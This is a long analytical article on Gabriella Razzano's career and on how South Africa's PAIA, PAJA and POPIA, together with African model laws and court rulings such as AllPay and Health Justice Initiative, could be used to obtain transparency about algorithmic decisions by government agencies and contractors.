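# Gabriella Razzano on access to information law and algorithmic transparency

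## South Africa's access to information law and Razzano's part in the field

Access to information laws, also called freedom-of-information laws, let people demand records held by the state and, in some countries, by companies. South Africa's *Promotion of Access to Information Act, 2000*, or PAIA, covers both. Most of it came into force in March 2001. Gabriella Razzano is a South African lawyer and researcher who worked on access to information laws before she turned to the governance of data and AI. She and several co-authors have argued that people should be able to use these laws on decisions that governments and companies make with software. The aim is usually called algorithmic transparency, which means giving outsiders enough information about a decision system to understand, check and challenge it. Whether PAIA can serve that aim depends on exactly what it entitles a person to.

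Razzano studied law and sociology at the University of Cape Town, clerked for Justice Yacoob at the Constitutional Court, and then joined the Open Democracy Advice Centre (ODAC), a legal non-profit in Cape Town. By 2013 she was its head of legal research. Mackay's short newspaper profile from that year, *Head of Legal Research*, also lists her on the original drafting team of the African Union's Model Law on Access to Information, a template for national laws that also covers some companies. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights adopted it in February 2013. She later became ODAC's executive director but has since left that post. For three years she chaired the working group of the African Platform on Access to Information (APAI), a coalition. The APAI Working Group (2015) counted nine member organisations in it, including ODAC. The exact years she was chair are unclear. An undated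 profile from SAIIA, a South African foreign-policy institute, lists her as both chair and head of legal research. Her profile at the Atlantic Fellows for Social and Economic Equity still lists her as chairperson, but her author page at The Conversation describes the role in the past tense, which is probably right.

Her later posts are in technology and data policy. She co-founded OpenUp, a civic technology organisation in Cape Town, and is now its executive director. An undated conference profile on Sched describes her as a former senior research fellow at Research ICT Africa, where she worked on data governance, digital identity and privacy. Civic Tech Africa lists her as a doctoral fellow at WISER, a research institute at the University of the Witwatersrand, and as an adviser to the African AI Observatory. According to her WISER profile, she also helped to draft the African Data Policy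 Framework.

### How a PAIA request works

Section 32 of the Constitution gives everyone a right of access to any information that the state holds, and to information that another person holds if they need it to exercise or protect a right. Parliament passed PAIA to put both parts of section 32 into practice. According to its preamble, the secretive culture of public and private bodies before April 1994 "often led to an abuse of power and human rights violations".

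Almost any person or company can request records under the Act. The definition of a requester does not require citizenship, although the request form calls for a postal address or fax number in South Africa. The main exclusion is that one government department cannot use the Act to get records from another. Someone who cannot write because of illiteracy or disability may make the request orally, and the official must then write it down.

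The request goes to the body's information officer, in most cases its most senior official, and must contain enough detail for staff to identify the record. This is hard to do for software, because a person may not know that a system exists or which documents describe it. PAIA partly addresses this by requiring every public body to publish a manual that describes the subjects on which it holds records and the categories of records under each. The statutory list of contents does not mention decision software, so a body could presumably publish a complete manual without revealing that it uses any.

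A requester can obtain a *record* of any age. PAIA defines a record as recorded information in any form or medium that a body possesses or controls, whether or not the body created it. Records that an independent contractor holds in that capacity count as the body's own. For data on a computer, the body must also supply a printed copy of information derived from the record, if it can produce one with its ordinary equipment and expertise. These rules are generous, but the information must already exist, and the Act places no general duty on officials to write an explanation of how a system works. If nobody documented the system, the official can answer that no record exists. The official must do so under oath or affirmation, with a full account of the search, and the requester can challenge the answer as a refusal.

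A PAIA request to a public body also excludes records containing personal information about the requester. Requests for those records fall under section 23 of the Protection of Personal Information Act 4 of 2013 (POPIA), South Africa's data protection law. A person turned down for a state benefit who wants both their own file and the rules the software applied may therefore need to make a request under each statute. Werksmans' *The PAIA and POPIA dichotomy*, a law firm's note to clients, reports that people often confuse the two and warns that choosing the wrong one can in effect invalidate the request.

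The officer has 30 days to decide and can extend this once by up to 30 more days, for example where the request covers a large number of records. If the record might contain a third party's private or commercial information, the officer has 21 days to notify that party, who then has 21 days to object. In that case, the 30 days for a decision run from the notification. Silence past the deadline counts as refusal, so an official can't block a requester indefinitely by never replying and leaving them with no decision to appeal.

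### Refusals and the public-interest override

An officer can refuse a request only on the grounds in the Act. The officer *must* refuse if disclosure would unreasonably expose another person's private information, endanger someone's life, or breach a contractual duty of confidence. The officer must also refuse to release legally privileged records, a third party's trade secrets, and other commercial or technical information whose release would probably harm that party. The officer *may* refuse to release drafts, advice or reports prepared to help make a decision, material that would weaken the security of a computer system, records that would take an unreasonable amount of work to process, or methods for detecting breaches of the law if disclosure would undermine them.

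The law has a separate ground for refusing access to computer programs. An officer may refuse to hand over a program that the state or a public body owns, except to the extent that the requester needs it to read another record. If a supplier owns the program and its code is a trade secret, the officer must refuse. Buying a system instead of building one can therefore oblige the officer to keep at least the code secret.

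The grounds for refusal apply to information and do not automatically cover whole documents. If an officer can reasonably separate the protected parts from the rest, the officer must give the requester the rest. A normal outcome is a contract with the prices blacked out or a technical specification without its security settings.

A public-interest override applies to nearly all of these grounds, under section 46 for public bodies and section 70 for private ones. The officer must release a record if two conditions are both met. The record must reveal evidence of a substantial breach of the law, or of an imminent and serious risk to public safety or the environment, and the public interest in disclosure must clearly outweigh the harm that the refusal ground guards against. The override originally excluded tax records, but the courts have held that exclusion unconstitutional.

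This is a high bar for algorithmic transparency. A scoring tool can be inaccurate, or hard on poor applicants, without substantially breaching the law, and its errors will seldom threaten public safety in the ordinary sense. Even a strong public interest is not enough on its own. The requester also has to argue that a record reveals unlawful conduct without having read it.

### Appeal, complaint and court

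The first remedy after a refusal depends on which body refused. If it was a national or provincial department or a municipality, the requester can appeal internally to the responsible minister, the provincial equivalent or a person whom the municipal council has designated. The requester normally has 60 days to lodge the appeal and the authority has 30 days to answer. Failure to answer again counts as a refusal. Other public bodies and all private bodies have no internal appeal.

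Since 30 June 2021, requesters have also had 180 days from a decision to complain to the Information Regulator, which enforces both PAIA and POPIA. They must first use any internal appeal available. The Regulator can try to settle the dispute, demand information, and issue an enforcement notice that overturns the refusal. An information officer or company head who defies such a notice commits an offence and risks up to three years in prison. If a department doesn't respond, a requester who appeals at once can reach the Regulator after about 60 days. The Act sets no deadline for the Regulator's investigation.

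The last step is an application to court, again within 180 days. A requester who has lost an internal appeal can apply directly, but where a body has no internal appeal, section 78 seems to send the requester to the Regulator first. The requester is in a fairly strong position in court, because the party defending the refusal must show that it complied with the Act, and the judge may inspect the disputed record in private, whatever ground the body relied on. For people who can afford to litigate, this partly solves the circularity in the override, since a judge can look for the evidence of illegality that the requester could only guess at.

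### Asking a company

Under section 11, a requester's right of access to information held by a public body does not depend on the reason they give or the reason the officer suspects. A journalist, a competitor and a curious reader therefore have the same right.

Section 50 sets a different test for a *private body*, PAIA's term for a company or other non-state holder of records. The requester must need the record to exercise or protect a right. The form asks them to name the right and explain why they need that particular record. Any right will do, as Werksmans point out, so a rejected job applicant might rely on the right to equality. General curiosity about how a company's system treats people is not enough. The test therefore favours a person with a concrete grievance over a researcher who wants to find out whether there are grounds for one. Unlike section 11, section 50 covers records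 containing the requester's own personal information.

A single organisation can fall into both categories. Under section 8, a company that performs a public function under legislation is a public body for the records of that function and a private body for all its other records. The test that applies therefore depends on what the record is about, not on who owns the company. The refusal grounds for private bodies largely match those for public bodies, and they allow a company to withhold its own trade secrets and computer programs.

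### Reasons for decisions, and limits on automated profiling

Someone who has lost a benefit or a loan may have little use for a file of documents. They want to know why it happened or to have a person look at the case again. Two other statutes address these needs. South Africa's *Promotion of Administrative Justice Act, 2000* (PAJA) covers reasons, and section 71 of POPIA covers certain automated decisions, meaning decisions about a person that software makes wholly or partly.

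| Law | What it gives | To whom | Against whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIA, section 11 | Existing records | Almost anyone, with no need for a reason | Public bodies |
| PAIA, section 50 | Existing records | Anyone who needs the record to exercise or protect a right | Private bodies |
| PAJA, section 5 | Written reasons | A person whose rights an administrative action has materially harmed | State bodies, and private persons exercising public power |
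| POPIA, section 71 | Protection from some decisions based solely on automated profiling | The person profiled | Public and private bodies |

PAJA fills the gap that PAIA leaves by obliging an official to write something new. The person affected has 90 days from learning of the decision to ask for reasons, and the administrator has another 90 days to give adequate ones in writing. The administrator can depart from this duty where that is reasonable and justifiable. If no adequate reasons arrive, a court reviewing the decision must presume, unless someone proves otherwise, that the administrator had no good reason for it. An agency that cannot explain what its software did therefore has a weak defence on review, whatever the cause of its ignorance. PAJA does not define "adequate", though, so it is unclear whether a one-line statement that an applicant failed an income check would satisfy a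 judge. An officer cannot use PAIA's protection for internal deliberations to withhold a statement of reasons that PAJA requires.

Section 71 of POPIA is the only one of these provisions that Parliament wrote to address automation. The gazetted text, hosted by ICT Policy Africa, protects people from decisions that have legal consequences for them or affect them substantially, if those decisions are based solely on automated processing intended to profile them. Such a profile might cover their performance at work or their creditworthiness. *Artificial Intelligence has POPIA implications*, a note by the law firm Webber Wentzel, applies this to a bank that uses AI to profile loan applicants. The bank may not accept or reject an applicant based on the profile alone unless an exception applies.

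The exceptions are wide. One covers decisions connected with a contract, if the bank has granted the person's request or taken appropriate measures to protect their interests. Another covers decisions under a law or code of conduct that contains its own protective measures. The contract exception contains the closest thing to a right of explanation. According to the wording on acts.co.za, its "appropriate measures" must let the person make representations and must give them enough information about the "underlying logic" of the processing to do so. Read literally, that duty does not extend to the exception for decisions under a law, which a government agency would be most likely to rely on.

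Novazi (2025), in *Automated Decision-Making and the Right to an Explanation Under POPIA*, reads the duty to inform more broadly, in combination with other sections of the Act, but still finds no explicit right to an explanation and recommends that Parliament add one. It is also unsettled whether section 71 forbids these decisions outright or only lets a person object to them. Novazi sees the word "solely" as the larger weakness, because an organisation can have an employee approve whatever the software recommends and then argue that section 71 no longer applies. Under European guidelines, human review counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the result. POPIA contains no comparable test, so an applicant may have no claim under section 71 if a clerk reviewed the refusal for even a few seconds.

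## The case for applying access to information law to automated state decisions

In *COVID19*, a May 2020 essay for the news site Daily Maverick, Razzano (2020) gave the South African government two out of ten for openness two months into its Covid-19 lockdown. She praised it for putting reliable information about public services in one place and obliging South African websites to link to it, but she could not find the basis for the lockdown rules. Scientists were reportedly having trouble getting data out of the Department of Health, and news reports had said that officials were holding back their epidemiological modelling to avoid panic. Officials released some of the modelling 76 days after the first confirmed case, in a few PowerPoint presentations with little about the underlying assumptions.

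Razzano asked the government to publish "the data, information and the reasoning behind those decisions", mainly on legal grounds. The Constitution lets the state limit rights such as freedom of movement only where the limit is reasonable and justifiable, which depends partly on whether a less restrictive measure would have worked. The Disaster Management Act lets the minister issue directions only where they are necessary for listed purposes such as protecting the public. People outside government can't judge necessity without the evidence. Razzano cited the French data regulator, which by her account would not support a contact-tracing app without evidence that it helped against the disease.

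She also distinguished data from reasons. Infection figures show what the government knew, but not why it chose one restriction over another. South African law gave her little help in getting either. PAIA excludes Cabinet records, so it could not give access to papers that informed the ministers whom the government consulted, and it has no urgent procedure. PAJA's right to written reasons does not cover decisions by the executive.

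That left Rule 53 of the Uniform Rules of Court, which applies once someone has asked a court to review a decision. In 2017 the High Court held that a litigant could use it to compel the executive to give reasons. The Constitutional Court did not settle the point on appeal because the dispute had become moot. In a minority judgment, Justice Jafta warned against expanding the rule. Razzano thought that people could use this route, but that nobody should have to sue to learn why the government had acted.

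The essay is about lockdown decisions that ministers made, not automated ones, but a computer model with undisclosed assumptions had informed the government's response. Razzano's request would apply equally well to a scoring system, where it would ask for the data used, the designers' assumptions, and officials' reasons for acting on the result.

### From AI exceptionalism to access laws

*Responsible artificial intelligence in Africa* (Plantinga, Shilongo and colleagues, 2024), published four years later in the journal *Data & Policy*, made an explicit argument about software. Razzano is the last of its six authors. According to the contribution statement, she helped to write the first draft, while Plantinga and Shilongo devised the study and other co-authors searched for the documents. The published record doesn't show how much of the argument is hers.

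For this desk review, the researchers read policy documents, legislation and government websites from twelve African countries, mostly in the south and east of the continent, where their research partners worked. They took their list of topics from UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, a voluntary text that all 193 member states signed. They searched for words related to algorithms, automation and intelligence, then read the promising documents closely. Most of the material dated from 2018 to 2023, though they also included influential older texts. They left out court judgments, departments' internal policies and evidence about whether governments were carrying out what they had enacted, so the review can show that a legal power exists but not whether anyone has used it.

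The argument starts from a worry about "exceptionalism", the belief that AI is so unlike earlier technology that it needs its own rules and institutions. Plantinga and colleagues think this belief leads governments to overlook laws they already have. The problems they foresee include duplicated regulators, more dependence on consultants and policy-making dominated by a small elite. One of their examples of an overlooked law is Botswana's Electronic Communications and Transactions Act of 2014. Under the act, whoever had an automated system programmed is accountable for the messages it sends, unless someone can prove that the system did not execute its programming properly. Parliament wrote that rule for online shopping and electronic contracts, but it also addresses who is accountable for the messages an AI system sends.

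Writing alone in *AI and Exclusion in Public Digital Systems*, Razzano made a similar point when she warned that speculation about the future distracts from the lessons of earlier digital projects in Africa. Neither she nor her co-authors claim that existing law is enough. The 2024 paper concedes that it is hard to say how much exceptionalism is warranted.

Administrative law, the rules that bind officials when they use public power, also supports the case. South Africa's 1997 white paper on public service, known as Batho Pele, calls on officials to be open, to give people better information and to let them remedy mistakes. PAJA gives people a right to reasons and also requires administrative action to be lawful, reasonable and fair. These duties apply whether an official makes a decision by hand or with software. Plantinga and colleagues add that the duties are growing more important as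 digital and AI suppliers take on a larger role in the public sector, with the potential for abuse, and cite a 2020 brief by Razzano on public-private partnerships.

They conclude from this that access to information laws have "a key role to play". Such laws can help people understand which information went into a decision and how officials used it, whether the decision was "algorithm-assisted or not". The last phrase is important because if the duty of openness attaches to the decision, a requester need not prove that the software counts as AI, and an agency can't avoid disclosure by replying that its software only matches two databases. Much of the software used to refuse people public services is probably that simple, and a law written specifically for AI might not cover it.

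The argument is plausible but thin. It takes up about a paragraph of a 25-page paper. The passage does not mention PAIA or describe anyone obtaining a record about an algorithm, and the only access law it discusses is a bill that Namibia's National Assembly passed in 2022. The conclusion is best read as a claim about what these laws permit. Other organisations make much the same claim. ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression, holds that public institutions using AI must comply with the right to information.

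Plantinga and colleagues caution that many African states are still struggling to pass access laws at all. They add that where the laws exist, governments implement and enforce them poorly, partly because the laws conflict with secrecy laws and habits of secrecy, and partly because classifying and releasing records takes administrative work. Afrobarometer, a survey network, also found significant gaps in implementation even as Zambia became the 28th African state with such a law. It cites Ghana's finance ministry, which refused to give investigative journalists a contract between the revenue authority and a private company. A person asking about a decision system that the state bought from a company would need a similar document.

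Under the African Platform on Access to Information, a 2011 declaration, an access law should take precedence over secrecy laws and any other law that limits access, according to the Africa Freedom of Information Centre. Razzano later chaired the working group of the coalition that issued the declaration. But the declaration does not repeal secrecy laws, and giving access laws precedence would not provide the staff to go through the files.

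### What data protection law leaves out

Most countries that have legislated on automated decisions have done so through data protection law, so the case for using access law depends on what it would add. Plantinga and colleagues identify a gap in data protection law, crediting Razzano, Gillwald and colleagues (2020). Their *SADC Parliamentary Forum discussion paper* was written to inform a model law on the digital economy for the Southern African Development Community, a regional bloc. Data protection rules on automation cover only decisions and only personal data, so they leave out other uses of data and data that isn't about people.

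Even the stronger statutes in the 2024 review take this approach, protecting people whose personal data a machine has processed. Zambia's Data Protection Act lets them demand human intervention and contest the result. Rwanda's law defines profiling broadly enough to include predictions about someone's behaviour or movements.

Two kinds of system can therefore be left out. One is software that informs a decision without making it, such as a tool that ranks benefit recipients for a fraud check. The ranking has no legal effect by itself, and an official decides what to do next, but people's positions on the list still greatly affect what happens to them. OpenGlobalRights' *Why does algorithmic transparency matter and what can we do about it?* illustrates the danger with the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, in which a biased algorithm picked out families for investigation, leading to discrimination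 against thousands of people. The essay argues that public knowledge of the tool could have prevented the injustice. That is hard to know, but families who were unaware of the tool could not object to it.

The other kind uses data that identify nobody. A department might use census totals to decide which district gets a clinic. The Covid-19 modelling that Razzano wanted to see is probably of this kind. A forecast of infections across a population profiles no one, so section 71 of POPIA would not have covered it, even though the government used it in decisions that affected everybody.

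PAIA has neither limit, because its right of access applies to records, whatever they are about and however large a part an official played in the decision. Plantinga and colleagues do not list the records they have in mind, but PAIA's definition of a record is wide enough to cover most of the paperwork around a decision system. The table applies the Act's grounds for refusal to the most likely candidates.

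| Record | What a requester could learn | Likely obstacle under PAIA |
|---|---|---|
| Contract with a supplier | What the state bought, who owns it, and who must correct errors | The supplier's commercial information, or a contractual duty of confidence |
| Decision rules or specification | Which facts lead to a refusal, and which databases the software checks | Protection for methods of detecting breaches of the law |
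| Test results | How often the system was wrong, and for which people | The supplier's technical information, or the absence of any tests |
| Impact assessment | Which harms officials foresaw, and what they did about them | Protection for advice prepared to help make a decision |
| Source code | Exactly what the program does | The separate ground for computer programs |

The code is the hardest item to get and, for most people, the least useful. A refused applicant would learn more from a plain-language specification, and a journalist would learn more from a test report. Officials also have one less reason to refuse a request that leaves out the code.

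Impact assessments are the item least likely to exist. UNESCO's Recommendation urges governments to set a procedure for assessing the ethical impact of AI that public authorities use, but it is not binding. A PAIA request can establish that an agency never assessed its system. A sworn admission that nobody tested a tool before using it on the public could be valuable in court or in a newspaper.

### Records and explanations

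A more basic objection is that an access law provides only existing records, which usually don't include an explanation of a model's output. If the state refuses someone a benefit based on a machine-learning model's output, that person may obtain the contract, the user manual and the test report and still not know why they were refused, because nobody recorded the reason.

OECD's *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector*, a factsheet on a project that Gillwald co-led, derives algorithmic transparency from the democratic right to know. It separates transparency into access to the information and explainability, meaning whether a human can understand how an algorithm reached its result. An access law is designed to provide the first. Novazi divides explanations further, into accounts of a system's overall logic, how it works in particular situations, and what it did in a single case.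 Existing documents may well explain the overall logic, but they will explain a single case only if the software logged its reasons.

How serious this problem is depends on the software. Plantinga and colleagues distinguish systems in which people set fixed rules from systems that learn from data. With fixed rules, the record is almost an explanation in itself. An applicant who has the income threshold, the list of databases and their own file can work through the rules and find where they failed or where the software made a mistake. If the threshold is 600 rand a month and the file shows a deposit of 700 rand, little more needs explaining, but the applicant may still have a lot to dispute, such as whether a loan from a cousin counts as income.

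A learned model can't be read that way, because its internal numbers would mean nothing to the applicant and perhaps not much to the agency. People can usefully examine the data that trained it, how developers update it, and how accurate and fair its predictions are, if somebody kept records of these things. Such records show whether the model is trustworthy in general, but not why it refused a particular person.

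Razzano gives the best reply to the objection in her Covid-19 essay, which is to ask for the reasons as well as the information. She had to look beyond PAJA because she was dealing with executive decisions. A refused grant or permit is normally administrative action, so the right to written reasons should apply. It helps to request both, because the reasons identify which rule mattered and the records make those reasons easier to verify. If an official writes that an applicant "failed the income check", the specification shows what the software counts as income and the test report shows how often the check gives a wrong result.

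This reply works well for rule-based systems but only partly for learned ones, because an official who doesn't understand the model can't explain its output well. Making two requests, each with its own deadlines, is also a lot to ask of someone who has just lost their income.

Part of the remaining gap is a lack of documents, which legislators can address. The 2024 paper gives an example from environmental law, though it does not connect the example to access requests. South Africa's code of practice on air pollution modelling gives guidance on approved models and requires applicants to give the authorities enough information to decide properly. A similar duty on agencies that use decision software would create the records that a later requester needs. For personal data, Novazi identifies one existing source of insight in section 17 of POPIA, which deals with documenting how an organisation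 processes information.

### Harm to groups

Individual requests may also miss harm to a group. If the software wrongly turns away people from one province, or people who share a surname, the pattern appears only across thousands of cases. Each applicant sees only their own refusal and may put it down to bad luck or their own mistake.

Razzano supplied much of the material for this objection, though she was writing about privacy and did not discuss access laws. In *Understanding the theory of collective rights*, Razzano (2021) challenged the "privacy paradox", the observation that people say they value privacy but give their data away for little in return. She argued that the paradox assumes people have a choice. South Africa's social development department had collected biometric data from grant recipients for well over two decades, and more than 17 million people depended on grants in 2018.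 Someone who needs the money can't realistically refuse to give a fingerprint.

Consent therefore protects such a person very little. Individual consent also fails to address the risk to groups, because one person's data can expose others in the same group. Her example is the registration of refugees and immigrants. She concluded that people need recourse through bodies such as data protection authorities. She also wanted to explore collective arrangements such as data trusts, in which trustees manage data rights for many people.

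*Understanding the Theory of Collective Rights* draws on the economist Amartya Sen's argument that a right is insufficient for people who lack the means to use it. That argument also weighs against relying on access requests, because the people a bad system harms most may be the least likely to make them. Fewer than a fifth of South African internet users reported using online government services. People with so little experience of dealing with the state online are unlikely to know that a decision system exists, let alone which of its records to request.

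This objection is much weaker against PAIA than against POPIA and PAJA, which give rights to the person whose data or interests are at stake. Section 11 of PAIA lets almost anyone ask a public body for records, not only records about themselves. A legal clinic or a newspaper could request refusal rates by province, the results of tests on different groups, or the number of refusals that officials later reversed, without first finding a victim. Even if the agency has never compiled such figures, the Act's rule on information derived from computer records might help. Counting refusals by province in a database seems to fall under this rule, though an agency could dispute that. Such totals also avoid most of the problems with disclosing other people's private information.

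So one organisation can request information on behalf of many people, but those people gain no say over the system. Razzano returned to this issue in *Beneficial Visibility*, a later paper on women and social grants. She proposed that people should be visible to the state only as much as receiving benefits requires, and on terms they help to set. Her conditions include accessible information, attention to collective as well as individual interests and, ideally, a say in what the system does. An access law can help make information accessible, but it can't give people that say. She again suggested data trusts, which could negotiate with the state for grant recipients. Such a trust could presumably also file PAIA requests for its members, and would be better able to sustain appeals than any one of them.

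OpenGlobalRights instead suggests proactive disclosure, meaning that the state should publish the basic facts about each system before anyone asks. Chile's guidelines recommend that public bodies keep an online list, updated at least monthly, of automated systems that affect people's fundamental rights or their access to services and benefits. Each entry should give the system's name, purpose, version and owner, explain how it works, and state what types of data it uses and where to send a complaint. Such a list would reach people who would never file a request and show those who do what to ask for. It would also provide at least the outline of an explanation.

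Requests would still be needed alongside publication, since an agency is unlikely to volunteer a damning test report. Neither publication nor requests can rely on goodwill. In Colombia and Spain, civil society groups had to go to court after their requests for information about government algorithms were refused. OpenGlobalRights therefore calls for binding rules on what public bodies must disclose, whereas Chile's list is still a recommendation.

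## Companies that decide on the state's behalf or on their own

Disclosure rules that bind only public bodies would miss much of the software people deal with, because companies run it. Razzano wrote about companies that work for the state in *The public-private*, a policy brief that Research ICT Africa published in October 2020. Its case study is the payment of South Africa's social grants, which she treats as an early warning about AI in public services.

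### The Cash Paymaster Services affair

In February 2012 SASSA, the agency that administers the grants, signed a five-year contract with a private company, Cash Paymaster Services (CPS), to pay them out nationwide. According to Razzano, the state had been planning since 1996 to move grants onto digital systems and linked databases, and people had always assumed this would require a company's help. SASSA also wanted to collect biometric data from beneficiaries on a huge scale. It gave this as its reason for choosing CPS, and after signing the contract it had CPS collect the data too.

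CPS belonged to a group of companies owned by a holding company, Net1. Other companies in the group allegedly misused beneficiaries' personal data to sell them overpriced products, which pushed them further into debt. Razzano cites 2018 news reports alleging that of the R14 billion in grants CPS paid out each month, R550 million (about 4%) came back to Net1 for loans, insurance and other services. This suggests how much business the group did with people on grants, but not whether it found them through the grant database.

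Razzano's forecast depends on the arrangement between the agency and CPS, which she expects the state to repeat, although nothing in her account of CPS involves AI. A presidential commission had already proposed an AI institute as a public-private partnership. She describes AI as "data processing plus", meaning it carries all the risks of a large database and also produces decisions that somebody has to answer for. A company may not think it should answer for them. Razzano quotes Serge Belamant, a former chief executive of CPS: "We're not a government, we are a company. We work for profit."

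Taking the work back can also be hard. When payments later returned to SASSA, in partnership with the Post Office, employees went on strike over having to collect biometric data, and the collection had to stop for a time.

One scandal is weak evidence for a general forecast. Still, Razzano emphasizes that a company held the data and an agency depended on that company. Both conditions seem at least as likely when a company supplies machine-learning software, since few agencies could build such a system themselves.

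### AllPay and the duties of a contractor

A losing bidder, AllPay, challenged the CPS contract in court. The Constitutional Court heard the case in September 2013, on whether the award was lawful, and again in February 2014, on the remedy (Wild and Kota, 2014, *Allpay Consolidated Investment Holdings (Pty) Ltd and Others v The Chief Executive*). Razzano's brief wrongly dates the hearing to 2016, though it cites the remedy judgment of 17 April 2014. She may have been thinking of a later case about keeping the grants going, but the Court heard that one in March 2017, and Froneman and Madlanga (2017) wrote the judgments.

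The Court had found the award invalid partly because SASSA did not make clear what biometric checks it wanted, so only one bidder reached the second stage. In the Constitutional Court of South Africa's *Allpay Consolidated Investment Holdings (Pty) Ltd and Others v Chief Executive Officer* (2014), Justice Froneman declared the contract invalid but suspended the declaration while SASSA ran a new tender, because cancelling the contract at once might have stopped the grants. He rejected SASSA and CPS's argument that CPS could walk away from an invalid contract, because CPS had constitutional duties of its own.

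Razzano, drawing on the legal scholar Finn, calls the foundation of those duties "murky" and finds three possible bases for them in the judgment. Each would cover a different set of AI suppliers.

Froneman held that CPS was itself an organ of state. The Constitution gives that status to any institution that performs a public function under legislation, and he found that paying grants across the country was such a function, whether or not SASSA controlled the company. He called CPS the "gatekeeper" of the right to social security. A company whose software decides who receives a grant would probably also qualify as an organ of state, but one that only licenses software to SASSA might not, because SASSA's own staff would still be performing the function.

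The contract is another possible basis for a company's constitutional duties. The tender documents, which formed part of the contract, made the work subject to the Constitution, so CPS accepted those duties by signing. A software licensor could take on duties in the same way, but only if officials wrote them into the contract.

The Bill of Rights can also bind private parties directly. Because this needs no contract, it could apply to a bank or an insurer that has nothing to do with the state. But a private party's duty is mainly to avoid interfering with people's rights, which is narrower than the state's duty to fulfil them. Razzano credits the key sentence on this to Froneman, who was quoting Justice Nkabinde in an earlier case.

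Razzano concludes that the Court is willing to extend these duties to companies but is still working out why. That seems fair, though "murky" may be a little strong because Froneman stated the organ-of-state basis plainly. Razzano recommends data governance rules, accountability for decisions that AI produces, and above all remedies for citizens whose rights a company violates. She also notes that companies may have to assess risks to people's rights in advance. The brief does not mention PAIA or explain how a citizen would find out what a company had done.

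The AllPay litigation shows why that matters. The Constitutional Court recorded that AllPay had asked SASSA for data on how the contract was working and received none. Neither SASSA nor CPS would let AllPay's lawyers see various documents, including financial ones, even under a promise of confidentiality, so AllPay's financial expert had to work from public sources. Froneman called SASSA's stance "almost obstructionist", and a grant recipient without lawyers would probably have fared no better.

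### Getting a contractor's records

Froneman held that the operations and finances of the part of CPS's business that depended on its public function were open to public scrutiny, but that its other commercial interests were not. If SASSA awarded no new tender, CPS would have to file an audited statement of its profit from the contract.

PAIA makes a similar distinction, because it treats a company as a public body for records of any public function the company performs under legislation. On Froneman's reasoning, anyone could have asked CPS for its records on grant payments without giving a reason. They could also have asked SASSA, since a contractor's records count as the agency's own. If an AI supplier screens grant applications, anyone could presumably ask either the supplier or the agency for the screening rules.

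The loans and insurance would be harder to investigate because the Net1 companies that sold them were doing private business. A beneficiary would have to use section 50 and name the right at stake, and privacy is the obvious one for someone who wants to know how a lender got their details. Useful records would include any agreement to share data within the group and the criteria for choosing whom to approach. The right to request a company's records is unusual enough that Peltz-Steele (2019), in *Access to Information in the Private Sector*, presents it as an inspiration for American law.

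The African Union's *Model Law on Access to Information for Africa* (African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, 2013), which Razzano helped to draft, deals with contractors more directly. Its category of "relevant private body" covers companies owned, controlled or financed by public funds, to the extent of that financing, and companies that carry out a statutory or public function or service, to the extent of that function or service. Anyone may request information from such a company without giving a reason. PAIA already covers companies with public functions under legislation, but the Model Law would add those that only receive public money. The software licensor that might escape the organ-of-state test could well fall into this group.

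Several other provisions would help with decision software, although the drafters did not write them for it:

- Relevant private bodies must publish the rules and procedures that their officers use to make decisions about people's rights and benefits, within 30 days of producing or receiving them. The same deadline applies to contracts and to reports of test results.
- They must produce information about all their activities, which would make it harder to answer that no record exists.
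- They can't withhold a trade secret if releasing it would make their decisions more accountable, or if it relates to public spending.
- They may rely on an exemption only if the harm from disclosure demonstrably outweighs the public interest in it. PAIA's override also requires evidence of a serious breach of the law or a serious danger.

An officer could still refuse to release information that would prejudice the detection of crime, and this ground for refusal would come up with many fraud-detection tools. A bigger limitation is that the Model Law is not binding, so a person in South Africa cannot rely on it unless Parliament adopts its terms.

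The African Commission used the same category, relevant private bodies, in its *Declaration of principles on Freedom of Expression and Access to Information* (2019). Under Principle 29, these bodies should publish information of public interest without waiting for a request, including their decisions, budgets and spending. The duty applies only to activities that use public funds or perform public functions or services. CPS would have had to publish how it paid grants, but its sister companies would not have had to publish how they priced loans. It is less clear whether the duty would have covered the sharing of beneficiaries' data between these companies. There is a good argument for disclosure because the data came from the public function, but a company could dispute it.

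### Confidential contracts

Suppliers often ask the state to keep a contract secret. The Health Justice Initiative, a South African organisation, tested how far a promise of secrecy can defeat a PAIA request. In July 2021 it asked the health department for its Covid-19 vaccine contracts and the records of the negotiations. The department missed its deadline and did not answer an internal appeal. It then said that confidentiality agreements prevented disclosure, and would not confirm which companies it had signed with.

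The High Court in Pretoria ordered the department to hand over everything within ten days. Millar (2023), in *Health Justice Initiative v Minister of Health and Another*, held that a public body can't agree to a confidentiality clause and then use it to escape its duties of accountability and transparency. The department had not shown the court the clauses or explained which documents they covered. It also argued that disclosure would make suppliers reluctant to deal with South Africa. Millar replied that a body claiming commercial harm must show that the harm would occur, and the department had produced no evidence that it would.

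Millar also made the public-interest override easier to use. The department had argued that the requester must prove that the records would reveal a breach of the law or a serious danger. Millar put the burden on the party refusing access and warned against making the override an "insuperable barrier". This would help someone who suspects that a scoring system is unlawful but hasn't seen the documents. But he had already rejected the department's grounds for refusal, so he arguably didn't need the override to decide the case, and a later court may give his remarks on it less weight.

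According to Health Justice Initiative's *One-Sided Negotiations Part 2* (2024), the department released unredacted copies of its agreements with three companies and Gavi, a non-profit vaccine alliance. More documents followed in September and November 2023, more than two years after the request.

The ruling should make it much easier to get the contract for a decision system, including its price and the terms on liability for errors. It is a weaker precedent for getting details of the system's inner workings, because the request went to a department rather than a company and no supplier came to court to defend its secrets. Millar distinguished an earlier case, *Earthlife Africa v Eskom*, in which a court protected trade secrets, because that finding depended on the evidence of a particular witness. A software supplier could bring a similar witness, such as an engineer who could explain exactly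 how a competitor would exploit the scoring rules, and so give a judge far more to consider than the health department did.

### Banks and credit bureaus

A company that makes decisions purely for its own business owes the public less than one that decides on the state's behalf. For these companies, Plantinga and colleagues, in their 2024 paper, draw attention to codes of conduct under POPIA for South African banks and credit bureaus. A code with its own protective measures can exempt a lender's automated decisions from section 71's general rule, and the duty to explain the "underlying logic" may then not apply. The code could then determine how much a rejected borrower learns.

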